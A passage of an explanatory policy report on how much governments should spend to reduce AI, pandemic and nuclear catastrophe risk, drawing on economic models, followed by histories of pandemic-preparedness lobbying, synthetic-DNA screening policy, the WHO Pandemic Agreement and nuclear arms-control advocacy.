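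The result also depends on whose forecast one accepts. Ord's 10% for the century is about 1% a decade, the same as the baseline. With the other baseline values unchanged, spending is worthwhile only if the decade's risk exceeds about 0.25%. Spread evenly, the tournament experts' 3% by 2100 is about 0.4% a decade, enough to justify spending. The superforecasters' 0.38% is only 0.05% a decade, so the best amount to spend is zero. But the superforecasters may expect the risk to be concentrated in a few years, which would change the answer for those years.

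Jones's figure of one per cent of American GDP is roughly $290 billion a year, while Shulman and Thornley allow at most $1 billion a year for AI. The figures are so far apart because Shulman and Thornley priced a list of known measures, whereas Jones assumed that extra spending would keep reducing the risk, at a diminishing rate, long after a government had paid for everything on such a list. AI safety may not be able to use $290 billion a year, at least at first, because it needs trained researchers and ideas worth funding.

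Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, doubted that safety spending can be treated as separate from the pace of AI development. He pointed out in his *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops. If the most effective measure is to slow down, the main loss is growth and medical progress, which safety budgets don't include. He also noted that the United States spends between 0.6% and 1.2% of GDP on climate change, so spending 1% on a single global danger would not be unprecedented.

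Both calculations treat extinction as the sum of everyone's individual deaths. In *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025), the economist Judith Chevalier uses asteroid defence to test whether governments value it that way. By her rough calculations, the United States spent less than $2 billion on this defence from 2015 to 2024, and she guesses that it halved the risk. Over ten years, that lowers the chance of an impact fatal to the American population by about 0.0012 percentage points. Even a generous cost estimate of $3 billion implies a value of $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's method would suggest.

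The public seems to care about asteroids, since only 9% of American adults in a 2023 survey thought NASA should do nothing about them. Chevalier suggests that people may find it hard to judge whether spending on a very unlikely event is adequate. She also suspects that countries free-ride, because a country that deflects an asteroid protects everyone else too. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and other countries spend almost nothing.

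Her evidence is about what governments are willing to pay, which may be less than they should, so it counts more against expecting any legislature to spend 8% of GDP than against the claim that spending 8% would be worthwhile. Countries can also partly overcome free-riding by sharing costs. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion measure that lowers the risk by 0.1 points. On their cautious values, it would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that split the bill.

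### When preventing one catastrophe changes the value of preventing another

An ordinary cost-benefit test compares a project's benefits with its costs and takes everything else as given. In *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck found that this test can give the wrong answer when a society faces several catastrophes. They begin with an example that has only two.

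In this example, each catastrophe will certainly happen at a known future date unless society prevents it, and each halves consumption. If both happen, consumption falls to a quarter of what it would have been. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption today and 35% at the future date. Welfare at each date is minus one divided by consumption, so a given percentage loss reduces welfare more when people are poorer. A fall in consumption from 1 to 0.5 reduces welfare by one unit, and a further fall from 0.5 to 0.25 reduces it by two.

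| Choice | Consumption today | Consumption later | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

Preventing exactly one is best, even though the two catastrophes are identical and each passes the test by itself. Willingness to pay, the largest share of consumption a society would give up to avoid a harm, is 40% for one catastrophe, which is more than the 35% cost. But it is only 60% for both, not 80%. A society that has already given up 40% would therefore give up at most another 20 percentage points to prevent the second catastrophe, which is a third of its remaining 60% and so less than the 35% cost.

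The same example shows the effect of background risk, meaning the dangers that remain when one is removed. Society would pay 33% to prevent one catastrophe if it were the only threat, but 40% if the second were also coming, because a further halving of consumption hurts people more when they are going to be poorer anyway.

When several catastrophes are possible, the best policy may leave out the worst one. Martin and Pindyck give an example in which preventing a large catastrophe costs a third of consumption and is worth half, while preventing either of two smaller ones costs a fifth and is worth three-eighths. A government that could prevent only one should choose the large one. Preventing all three would be better than that, but the best choice is to prevent the two smaller ones and accept the large one. So if costs were this large, AI policy might not belong in the best package even if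 everybody agreed that AI was the worst of the three dangers.

In their full model, they convert each willingness to pay and each cost into a percentage change in welfare. The benefits of preventing several catastrophes then add, but the costs multiply, so each new cost compounds the ones before it. The government has to compare every possible combination of catastrophes to prevent, and with seven catastrophes there are 128.

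### Whether real budgets are large enough

The result holds only when the projects are large relative to the economy, either individually or in total. Otherwise, the ordinary test works. Martin and Pindyck consider a long list of minor catastrophes, where preventing each one costs 1.5% of consumption and brings a benefit worth 2%. It is best to prevent 17 of them if aversion to losses is moderate, and only six if it is stronger.

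Actual spending on catastrophes is far below this scale. The United States spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019, roughly one-hundredth of 1% of GDP. Even the $400 billion package would cost only about 0.14% of GDP a year. A cheap measure could still reduce the value of preventing the next catastrophe if its benefit were enormous, because it would make society much better off. But the package's estimated benefit is small as well. The cautious estimate of $646 billion is about a third of 1% of what Americans consume in a decade, and the most generous, $8 trillion, is about 4%. On the moderate setting, paying for the package would raise the benefit-to-cost ratio required of the next project by roughly those percentages, so a pandemic measure worth twice its cost would still easily qualify.

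At present budgets, Martin and Pindyck's result gives a government that funds AI safety no reason to drop its nuclear or pandemic policy. The result would start to matter if a government followed Jones's baseline and spent 15.8% of GDP on AI safety. People would then have much less left for everything else, and a costly biosecurity programme that had looked worthwhile might no longer be worth funding.

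The result is about a society's total consumption, so it has little bearing on an advocacy group or a donor. A group with six staff is too small to affect national consumption. It may have to choose one danger because it lacks the staff to work on more, but that would be true even if preventing one catastrophe had no effect on the value of preventing another.

### Seven catastrophes and lost lives

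Martin and Pindyck also applied their rule to seven real dangers. The table gives their estimates for two degrees of aversion to losses. Costs and willingness to pay are percentages of consumption given up permanently.

| Catastrophe | Cost of preventing | Willingness to pay, moderate aversion | Prevent? | Willingness to pay, strong aversion | Prevent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very deadly virus | 2 | 15.9 | Yes | 30.9 | Yes |
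| Nuclear terrorism | 3 | 8.6 | Yes | 14.1 | Yes |
| Floods | 2 | 6.1 | Yes | 9.6 | Yes |
| Storms | 2 | 5.1 | Yes | 8.2 | No |
| Climate catastrophe | 4 | 4.8 | No | 18.0 | Yes |
| Bioterrorism | 3 | 4.7 | Yes | 7.9 | No |
| Earthquakes | 1 | 1.1 | No | 2.0 | No |

Preventing any one of the seven catastrophes is worth the cost when it is considered alone, but preventing all seven is never the best choice with these settings. The priorities also change with how much people care about extreme losses. A climate catastrophe is unlikely in any given decade but very destructive, so when people care more about such losses, preventing it becomes much more important and displaces bioterrorism and storms as a priority.

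The virus stays on the list in both cases, and only a very large error in the estimates would remove it. The rest of the list is less secure. Floods, storms and earthquakes have decades of records, but the costs of preventing them are assumptions. The economists knew of no estimate of the cost of preventing the virus, so they made a best guess of 2%. They assumed that preventing bioterrorism would cost the same as preventing nuclear terrorism, a figure that includes inspecting every shipping container that enters the United States. They described the numbers as speculative and largely illustrative.

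The exercise does not include AI, and it leaves out nuclear war on the grounds that it is much less likely than the other catastrophes. The only nuclear catastrophe it includes is a terrorist attack with one or a few Hiroshima-sized bombs. The exercise therefore supports spending on pandemics, but a government cannot use it to decide how to divide money among pandemics, nuclear war and AI.

Martin and Pindyck's original model counts catastrophes as losses of consumption and converts deaths into an equivalent loss. Their later paper, *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (2020), models deaths directly. They consider pandemics that arrive about once every 50 years and kill 4% of the population on average, in a world that also suffers economic crises. They find that society should be willing to give up around 10% of consumption permanently to prevent such pandemics. For the United States in 2018,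 that would have been about $1 trillion a year, compared with about $8 billion for the entire budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Around 40% of this willingness to pay comes from the background risk of economic crises.

Prevention would probably cost far less than this maximum, and when costs are modest, the conflict between projects mostly disappears. Martin and Pindyck (2017) compared a deadly virus with nuclear terrorism in an earlier set of slides, *Death and Destruction in the Economics of Catastrophes*, and assumed that preventing either would cost 5% of consumption. Preventing both was best in most of the cases they tried. In one exception, which assumed a low value of life and a strong aversion to losses, preventing only nuclear terrorism was better.

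The 2020 paper also contains a warning that applies to every calculation in this section that multiplies deaths by the value of a statistical life. That value comes from people's choices about small risks, so it does not measure what they would pay to avoid a large one, or what a whole society could pay. Multiplying it by the number of Americans gives about $3,000 trillion, nearly four times all American output over the next 40 years. Martin and Pindyck therefore accept that it overstates what society would pay to prevent mass deaths. Even when they cut it by more than half, they find that preventing pandemics is worth 4% to 9% of consumption.

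This problem affects Shulman and Thornley less than Jones. Their package lowers each American's risk of death by about 5.5 in 10,000, which is not far from the risks labour economists study. The $100,000 figure is for a reduction of 100 in 10,000, and is more than most people earn in a year.

### When the catastrophe is extinction

In Martin and Pindyck's model, catastrophes always leave survivors, who can suffer another one later, but extinction can happen only once. Humanity has to survive every danger to survive the century, so if the dangers are independent, its chance of surviving is the product of its chances of surviving each one. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe at 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 0.1% from nuclear war, which makes the chance of avoiding all three 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.999, or 87.2%.

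Removing the risk from AI would replace 0.90 with 1 and raise the total to 96.9%, a gain of 9.7 percentage points. The table shows the gain from removing each danger, first with those figures and then with 5% for nuclear war. The 5% is the chance of a full-scale war, which Shulman and Thornley count as a global catastrophe.

| Danger removed | Gain with nuclear war at 0.1% | Gain with nuclear war at 5% |
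|---|---|---|
| AI | 9.7 points | 9.2 points |
| Engineered pandemics | 2.7 points | 2.6 points |
| Nuclear war | 0.09 points | 4.4 points |

In the first column, removing AI risk is worth about 111 times as much as removing the risk of nuclear war, but in the second it is worth about twice as much. The columns differ only in whether a nuclear war that kills billions but leaves survivors counts as a catastrophe, so the choice between them depends on how much weight you give to later generations.

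The second column probably understates AI and pandemics, because their figures still leave out catastrophes from which humanity would recover. The first column may understate the importance of nuclear war, because Ord's 0.1% does not include all of the indirect danger. A war that did not end civilisation could make it more vulnerable to something else, such as a pandemic that a weakened health system could not contain.

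Background risk has opposite effects in the two models. In Martin and Pindyck's example, the second catastrophe raises the value of preventing the first from 33% to 40% of consumption. In the survival calculation, the other dangers lower the value of removing AI risk from 10 points to 9.7, because some people saved from AI would die in a pandemic or a war anyway. Jones likewise treats other existential risks as a reason to discount the future a little more, and expects them to make little difference if they are small.

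Preventing one catastrophe makes it less urgent to prevent the next if catastrophes leave survivors, but more valuable if they cause extinction, because humanity is then more likely to have a future to protect. For example, once the risk of extinction from AI is gone, removing pandemic risk adds 3.0 points to humanity's chance of survival instead of 2.7. Both effects are small at these probabilities. But if the other dangers had a 50% chance of ending humanity, removing AI risk would add only 5 points, and a government that had done so would still face most of the original risk.

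All these gains assume that a government could remove a risk completely, which no real policy would do. A budget should instead depend on how much risk the next billion dollars would remove. Suppose that a billion dollars would cut the current risk from AI by 1% and the current risk from nuclear war by 3%. The nuclear programme is the better buy under the 5% figure for nuclear war, since it adds 0.13 points and the AI programme adds 0.09. Under the 0.1% figure, the AI programme adds 37 times as much as the nuclear one. Nobody has reliable estimates of how much a billion dollars would cut either risk, and specialists disagree about whether some nuclear measures would help at all.

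The percentages would also fall as spending rose, because measures against the same danger overlap. Shulman and Thornley illustrate this with engineered pathogens. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a pathogen escapes and infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak then causes an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance, and a monitoring network would halve the second. Either measure alone would cut the total risk by half a percentage point. If the government already has one, adding the other would cut it by only a quarter of a point.

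Shulman and Thornley expect that a government guided by ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that gave enormous weight to future generations. The government focused on future generations would spend less on nuclear war and more on AI and pandemics, but the cost-benefit government would already have paid for the best measures against AI and pandemics. The cost-benefit government would leave out some measures that mainly help later generations, such as refuges where a few people could survive and rebuild. Shulman and Thornley would let voters decide how much to spend on those. If Americans were willing to pay $5 each per year, the government would have $1.65 billion a year for refuges, which Shulman and Thornley think would be enough to build extensive ones.

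## Lobbying for pandemic preparedness

Pandemic preparedness can pass a cost-benefit test without appealing to future generations or forecasts of extinction. In 2021, its supporters could also point to COVID-19, and the president had requested funding. Guarding Against Pandemics, a billionaire-backed advocacy group, lobbied Congress for that funding but failed to get it.

### The $30 billion plan

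President Biden proposed spending $30 billion on pandemic preparedness over four years in March 2021, as part of the $2.3 trillion American Jobs Plan. According to Common Dreams' *'Stunning': Democrats Considering Major Cuts to Future Pandemic Preparedness*, the money would have gone to improving the production of vaccines and treatments, training staff for epidemic response and building up the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of drugs and medical supplies. It would also have funded research on antivirals that work against many viruses and on universal vaccines for the most likely threats, such as influenza.

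The plan came to $7.5 billion a year, about a quarter of what the biological measures in Shulman and Thornley's package would cost. It was still a large increase, given that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was spending about $500 million a year on emerging diseases when COVID-19 reached the United States.

The main purpose of Guarding Against Pandemics was to win this money. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, funded the group, and his brother Gabe, a former trader and congressional aide, ran it. Gabe told Lee Harris, who covered the campaign for *The American Prospect* in September 2021, that he looked for neglected causes the way a trader looks for good bets that others have missed. He wanted the United States to be able to design and approve a vaccine within 100 days of identifying an outbreak. For COVID-19, that would have meant a vaccine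 by May 2020, seven months before the first American authorisation.

The group spent little on advertising compared with the $30 billion it hoped to win. According to InfluenceWatch, a website run by the conservative Capital Research Center, it spent an initial $150,000 on broadcast advertisements in Washington and in the home states of key Democratic senators, including Joe Manchin and Kyrsten Sinema. It spent more, around $500,000, on a Denver ballot measure that would have raised the city's marijuana tax to fund pandemic research, but voters rejected the measure.

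Most of the effort deliberately went into private persuasion. The Hill's *Schumer pressed on pandemic preparedness funding in meeting with advocate* reported that Gabe Bankman-Fried met Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, to argue for the full sum. Sam Bankman-Fried told Harris that few people had made preparedness part of their political identity, and he feared that a public fight would leave it stuck in the usual gridlock. He argued that once a pandemic is out of control, every response infringes on something people care about deeply, so it is better to act before anyone sees a choice between health and freedom.

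By August 2021 Democrats were fitting their priorities into a $3.5 trillion budget bill, and reporters learned that the $30 billion might shrink to $5 billion. In early September the president's science adviser, Eric Lander, presented a $65.3 billion preparedness plan but said the White House would initially ask Congress for only about $15 billion. Twenty Democrats had signed a letter asking for the full $30 billion. Bernie Sanders, who chaired the Senate Budget Committee and had supported pandemic spending since at least 2005, did not sign. He was trying to add dental, hearing and vision benefits to Medicare in the same bill.

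The bill contained nothing close to $30 billion for pandemic preparedness even before Manchin ended the negotiations in December 2021. The smaller law that Democrats passed the next summer, the Inflation Reduction Act, did not revive the plan. Theodore Schleifer of the news site Puck, in a passage reproduced on the Election Law Blog, wrote in 2022 that the brothers' lobbying had "basically failed to date".

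### Ballot measures and candidates

The brothers then tried to bypass Congress by backing a pandemic-prevention ballot measure in California, which never reached a vote. They also began to support candidates for Congress.

American election law complicated this second effort. According to NBC News' *Brothers behind Democrats' 'crypto PAC' say they're actually pandemic-focused*, Guarding Against Pandemics was a 501(c)(4) non-profit that vetted candidates from both parties and endorsed those it expected to be "champions" of preparedness. Sam Bankman-Fried separately funded Protect Our Future, a super PAC that spent heavily in Democratic primaries. Sceptics noticed that several of the champions were also friendly to the cryptocurrency industry, and that Bankman-Fried had given $2 million to a PAC whose stated goal was to advance crypto-friendly candidates. Outsiders could not easily tell whether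 the motive was pandemic preparedness or cryptocurrency, which was a handicap for a group asking politicians to trust its judgement about pandemics.

The largest test was the May 2022 Democratic primary in Oregon's new sixth congressional district. The super PAC Protect Our Future spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, a first-time candidate who had worked on AI and pandemic policy at research institutes. Flynn received about 13,000 votes, or 18%, which meant the super PAC had spent more than $750 per vote. He lost to Andrea Salinas, a state legislator who received twice as many votes.

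Flynn's defeat is poor evidence about whether voters care about pandemics, because he was also a newcomer backed by an out-of-state billionaire, and those facts dominated coverage of the race. Protect Our Future also supported candidates who won that year, including Maxwell Frost in Florida. But a few sympathetic new members of Congress could not revive a spending plan that party leaders had already dropped, and the money for further races ended when FTX collapsed in November 2022.

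### Why Congress did not pay

The usual explanation is that too few voters were asking for the money. Eric Levitz of *New York* magazine, quoted in Common Dreams, pointed out that the people with most at stake in preventing the next pandemic do not know who they are. Nobody who died of COVID-19 could have known in 2019 that their life might depend on the CDC's budget. By contrast, AARP, the lobby for older Americans, would complain at once if Democrats gave up on the new Medicare benefits.

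In 2022 a participant in an online discussion gave a second-hand account, describing a conversation with a former senior Biden official who had been one of the main links between the White House and Congress during the negotiations. The official reportedly said that the administration couldn't fight effectively for the money because constituents were not demanding it. The same participant had heard Gabe Bankman-Fried say in a talk that Democratic leaders had asked members of Congress for their top three priorities, and that few or none had named pandemic preparedness.

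Taken alone, this is weak evidence. The official is anonymous, the participant was writing from memory, and the story about the top three priorities had passed from party leaders to Gabe Bankman-Fried to a listener before anyone wrote it down. A White House negotiator also has a reason to blame a lack of voter demand, since the White House had cut its own request in half. The account gains some weight because it agrees with what Levitz and Harris wrote in 2021, before anyone needed an excuse for the outcome. The lack of demand was also awkward for Gabe Bankman-Fried to admit, because creating demand was arguably part of a campaign group's job.

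In the summer of 2021, the left-leaning polling group Data for Progress found that 71% of voters, including 60% of Republicans, wanted Congress to spend the $30 billion. But people can approve of a programme without making it a priority, and a congressional office is much more likely to hear from people who do prioritise it.

The missing constituency cannot fully explain why the preparedness funding failed, however. Dental and vision benefits had AARP behind them, and they did not become law either. Democrats held exactly half the seats in the Senate, so Manchin's objection to the size of the bill threatened everything in it. In 2022 Congress also failed to approve $10 billion for the ongoing COVID-19 pandemic, so it was unlikely to approve three times as much for a disease that did not yet exist. Bloomberg Government's *HEALTH CARE BRIEFING* reported that the dispute over that $10 billion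 had shaken drug companies' confidence that the government would keep buying pandemic treatments.

The choice of tactics probably made things worse. The plan was less than 1% of the $3.5 trillion bill, small enough to pass unnoticed, and some of the experts Harris interviewed hoped it would. That works while a bill is growing, but Harris observed that when leaders have to cut, a small item without a popular following is among the first to go. The $150,000 spent on advertising was far too little to show whether a loud public campaign would have done better.

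### The preparedness act

Public-health organisations had been lobbying on pandemics for much longer, and their main achievement is the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act. Congress passed it in December 2006, after the terrorist and anthrax attacks of 2001, Hurricane Katrina, and a sharp rise in human cases of H5N1 bird flu. In *Preparing for and Responding to Future Public Health Security Threats*, Inglesby (2023) told a House subcommittee how the law developed and what his organisation, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, contributed.

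The 2006 act put the Secretary of Health and Human Services in charge of the federal medical response to emergencies and created a preparedness office in the department. It also set up the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which helps companies through the late stages of developing vaccines, drugs and tests, where many promising products had failed for lack of money. The center had interviewed developers about what would draw them into this work and had argued strongly for creating BARDA. When Congress renewed the act in 2013, it let the Food and Drug Administration authorise unapproved products before an emergency began. The 2019 renewal required the preparedness office to keep an up-to-date assessment of national security threats, as Inglesby had recommended in testimony the year before.

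Inglesby was describing his own center's influence, and Congress might have done some of this without its advice. But his claims are specific, and the center contributed at each stage through testimony, studies of the stockpile and guidance for hospitals. Guarding Against Pandemics, by contrast, had less than a year to win approval for one large request.

Experts have been less successful at securing money. Congress authorises a programme in one law and must then fund it through a separate appropriation. The 2019 renewal expanded an emergency fund for fast-moving outbreaks, and a law of December 2022 created a White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy. When Inglesby testified in May 2023, Congress had given neither any money.

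The Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act used to attract very little opposition. In 2018 a Senate committee approved its second renewal by 22 votes to 1, according to Pink Sheet's *Biodefense Bill Moving In Senate; Still Debate Over Best Approach For Flu*. Congress missed the September 2023 deadline for the next renewal, the first since COVID-19, and many provisions expired. That November more than 100 organisations, including the American Hospital Association, asked for a five-year extension. Congress instead extended several provisions temporarily, with the last extension running to September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2025). Negotiators put a full renewal into a spending package in December 2024, but after Donald Trump and Elon Musk attacked the package, Republican leaders dropped the renewal and most of the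 other health measures.

The latest attempt began on 24 November 2026, when Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Neal Dunn, a Republican, introduced a new bill whose title no longer contains the word "pandemic". In her announcement, *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2026), Trahan blames the lapse for uncertainty among health agencies and the companies that supply them. If the bill does not pass before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

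### Budgets and offices in 2026

An expired authorisation does not close a programme that Congress continues to fund, so cuts to budgets and staff have mattered more. A working group at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reviewed them in February 2026. Its lead author, Paul Friedrichs, had been the first head of the White House pandemic office under Biden. Friedrichs (2026), in *American Biodefense*, reports that the Trump administration's budget request for 2026 would remove $3.4 billion of $30.3 billion in biodefence funding, or about 11%. (That total covers many more programmes than the roughly $3 billion the United States spent on biosecurity in 2019.)

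The 11% excludes cuts to the research and public-health systems that biodefence depends on. The administration proposed, and had begun to make, cuts of 35% to BARDA, 40% to the National Institutes of Health and more than half to state and local public health. Congress often rejects large parts of a budget request, but the administration had already ended the health department's funding for research on mRNA vaccines, the technology used in the fastest-developed COVID-19 vaccines. Its withdrawal from the World Health Organization (WHO) had also reduced the foreign disease samples reaching the United States by 60%.

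Friedrichs and his colleagues asked for a White House biopreparedness office with influence over budgets, and for the return of a unit that had analysed biological threats for the Director of National Intelligence. Both requests would largely restore what the government had recently had. The government was filling some posts. CIDRAP's *Nominees to lead CDC, pandemic preparedness office move forward* reported that a Senate committee approved nominees to lead the CDC and the federal preparedness office in July 2026.

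### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Advocates have made more progress on screening orders for synthetic DNA, which costs the government very little. Laboratories routinely order custom-made DNA from companies, and can now also make it on site with a benchtop machine. Someone who wanted a dangerous virus could try to order its genes in pieces. To screen an order, a company compares each sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and checks that the customer has a legitimate use for it.

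The federal government first recommended nucleic acid screening in 2010. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces how this voluntary practice became a condition of federal research funding under Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and how a May 2025 order by Trump overrode the requirement and left the policy uncertain. Trump's order called for a replacement within three months, but the White House published it 15 months late, on 5 November 2026.

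The Nuclear Threat Initiative describes the new US policy on DNA screening in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The policy comes into full force in October 2027. Anyone with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, and benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the building blocks of DNA), verify customers and report suspicious orders. New benchtop machines must run only jobs authorised by an approved screening system. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

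The policy's largest gap is that it does not cover privately funded buyers. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, pointed out that a would-be terrorist could also get around the policy by ordering many fragments shorter than 50 nucleotides from different suppliers and joining them together. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, adds objections from Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins that the rules do not cover benchtop machines already in use and that a dangerous pathogen can be made without building its DNA from scratch. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has to write the standards and test the screening systems, but it is not guaranteed enough money to do so. A later president could also withdraw the policy.

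A law could cover every supplier and would be harder to undo. Three bills were before Congress in late 2026.

| Bill | What it would do | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S. 3741, from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar | Direct the Commerce Department to require screening of orders and customers | Introduced in January 2026 |
| H.R. 10197 | Improve the security of DNA synthesis in interstate and foreign commerce | In a House committee since August 2026 |
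| H.R. 3029 | Develop voluntary technical standards for screening | Passed the House in July 2026 |

*Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026) describes the Senate bill's requirements. The only bill to have passed either chamber does not require anyone to screen (House Science Committee, *Chairman Babin Applauds House Passage of Bipartisan Biosecurity and Geothermal Legislation*). The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) has endorsed the Cotton–Klobuchar bill and wants Congress to merge it with H.R. 10197 and pass the result early in 2027. NTI lobbies in much the same way as the Johns Hopkins center. Former congressional staff run NTI's government relations programme, which it says briefs members' offices and comments on draft legislation.

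Mandatory screening has organised supporters who would gain from it, which the $30 billion plan lacked. Companies that screen have to compete with companies that save money by not screening, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) emphasises, and major American suppliers now want one rule for the whole market. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) credits the measure's momentum to this industry support, national security concerns shared by both parties, and recent biosecurity incidents. It also warns of gridlock in Congress and of regulatory capture, in which the regulated companies come to control the rules.

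Screening has limits even if Congress makes it compulsory. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity non-profit, wants more than 80% of suppliers worldwide to screen by 2030, and 90% of suppliers to catch dangerous sequences in realistic tests. A determined buyer needs to find only one of the others, so Sentinel also wants companies and governments to disclose too little for anyone to know which supplier would let an order through. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, concede that screening only gene-length orders is no longer enough, because there are new ways to assemble genes from short fragments, and that AI agents may defeat many current screening systems. They say they would give screening lower priority if it stopped being robust. They also consider securing benchtop machines necessary for success, but know of nobody working on it full-time.

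### The WHO Pandemic Agreement

International negotiations have also produced a legally binding Pandemic Agreement, but countries cannot sign it until they agree on an annex about sharing pathogens. The World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states vote, adopted the agreement on 20 May 2025, according to WHO. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens and in return get fair access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them.

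Negotiators missed their first deadline, in May 2026, for finishing the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports that they recommitted to finishing by May 2027 after two weeks of talks in November. At the previous round, in September, they still disagreed about what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential, what a country must do when it finds one, and which laboratories and databases should take part. Several delegations saw no reason to rush decisions this important, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). In Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026), one of the agreement's architects saw more danger in delay. A finished agreement would still not bind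 the United States, which has left WHO.

### What existential-risk groups added

Pandemic policy already had advocates before donors and groups concerned with existential risk got involved. In 2021 the association of county and city health officials visited congressional offices to defend the same $30 billion, and a former CDC director made the case in the press. Guarding Against Pandemics added a rich donor, a willingness to spend on elections and a more specific technical goal, the 100-day vaccine. There is no sign that any of this changed what Congress spent.

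Long-term funding of specialists probably achieved more. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave the Johns Hopkins center $16 million in 2017, three years before COVID-19, because of the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks. The center was already influential and had helped to shape the 2006 act, so the grant supported work that was already effective. It is hard to say how much of the center's later success depended on that money.

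The newer groups widened the coalition for DNA screening, which had already been the subject of federal guidance since 2010. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which mainly works on AI policy, sent the White House its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* in July 2025 (Weathers, 2025). In 2026 the heads of the major AI laboratories joined AI sceptics, safety organisations and life scientists in asking Congress to make screening mandatory. GEN's *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* calls the subject a rare point of consensus among them. Health departments and hospitals have less reason to make such a measure their top priority, because it does not add to their budgets.

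COVID-19 at first helped lobbying for pandemic preparedness. Congress put $10 billion for future pandemics into its March 2021 relief law, and without the disease there would probably be no Pandemic Agreement. Later, COVID-19 hurt support for anything that resembled the public-health response to it. The Paragon Health Institute, a conservative think tank, noted that the preparedness act faced more scrutiny after the pandemic, and the vaccine technology that had worked best lost its federal research money. The act's lapse is less clear evidence of this, because the 2023 renewal also ran into a dispute about drug shortages that had little to do with COVID-19.

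Republicans who distrusted the CDC often wanted to regulate laboratories, partly because many believed the virus had escaped from one. Trump's May 2025 order restricted funding for risky pathogen research and also demanded the new screening policy. The politics of COVID-19 therefore hurt spending on vaccines and health departments but helped controls on engineered pathogens, the biological danger that most worries existential-risk groups. Those controls do not protect against natural outbreaks, and Gronvall supports screening but also wants more money for vaccine research and hospital readiness.

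## Lobbying to reduce nuclear risk

People have campaigned against nuclear weapons for almost as long as the weapons have existed. Veterans of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, founded the Federation of American Scientists in 1945 to argue for international control of atomic energy. The Arms Control Association, which promotes treaties and publishes a monthly journal, began in 1971. Ploughshares, a foundation that funds other groups' campaigns, began in 1981, when the world had more than 56,000 nuclear weapons, according to its *Forty-five years of building a safer world* (2026). In 2001 the media owner Ted Turner and Sam Nunn, a former chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, founded the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which also lobbies for DNA screening.

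Donors concerned about existential risk began funding work on nuclear war much later, when the field already had its own experts and disagreements.

### What the groups ask governments to do

Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, asks the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) to freeze the size of their nuclear forces and promise not to add warheads to their existing missiles and bombers. He also wants the United States and Russia to resume sustained talks on limiting their long-range weapons.

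NTI pays more attention to accidents, testing and the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries. Its *2025 Impact Report* (2026) describes NTI's campaign for "fail-safe" reviews, in which a government checks its own forces for weaknesses that could lead to an unauthorised, accidental or mistaken launch. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), which won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2017, wants every country to give up nuclear weapons.

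These aims can conflict. Nuclear deterrence is the theory that countries avoid attacking each other because they fear nuclear retaliation. People who reject this theory may worry that making arsenals safer also makes them permanent. The MacArthur Foundation, for decades one of the largest funders of nuclear work, used part of its final grants in the field to challenge the theory. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors concerned about existential risk, lists "future-proofing nuclear deterrence" first among the interests of its nuclear fund. Such donors tend to care more about whether a war would be enormous than about whether the weapons exist.

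### The fall in private funding

Private funding for this work was shrinking before the Cold War ended. *Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle, 2025) cites a count of 75 foundations making international security grants in 1984, 55 in 1988 and 25 in 1994. Some funders thought arms control had stalled, and the field's attention was moving to terrorism and civil wars.

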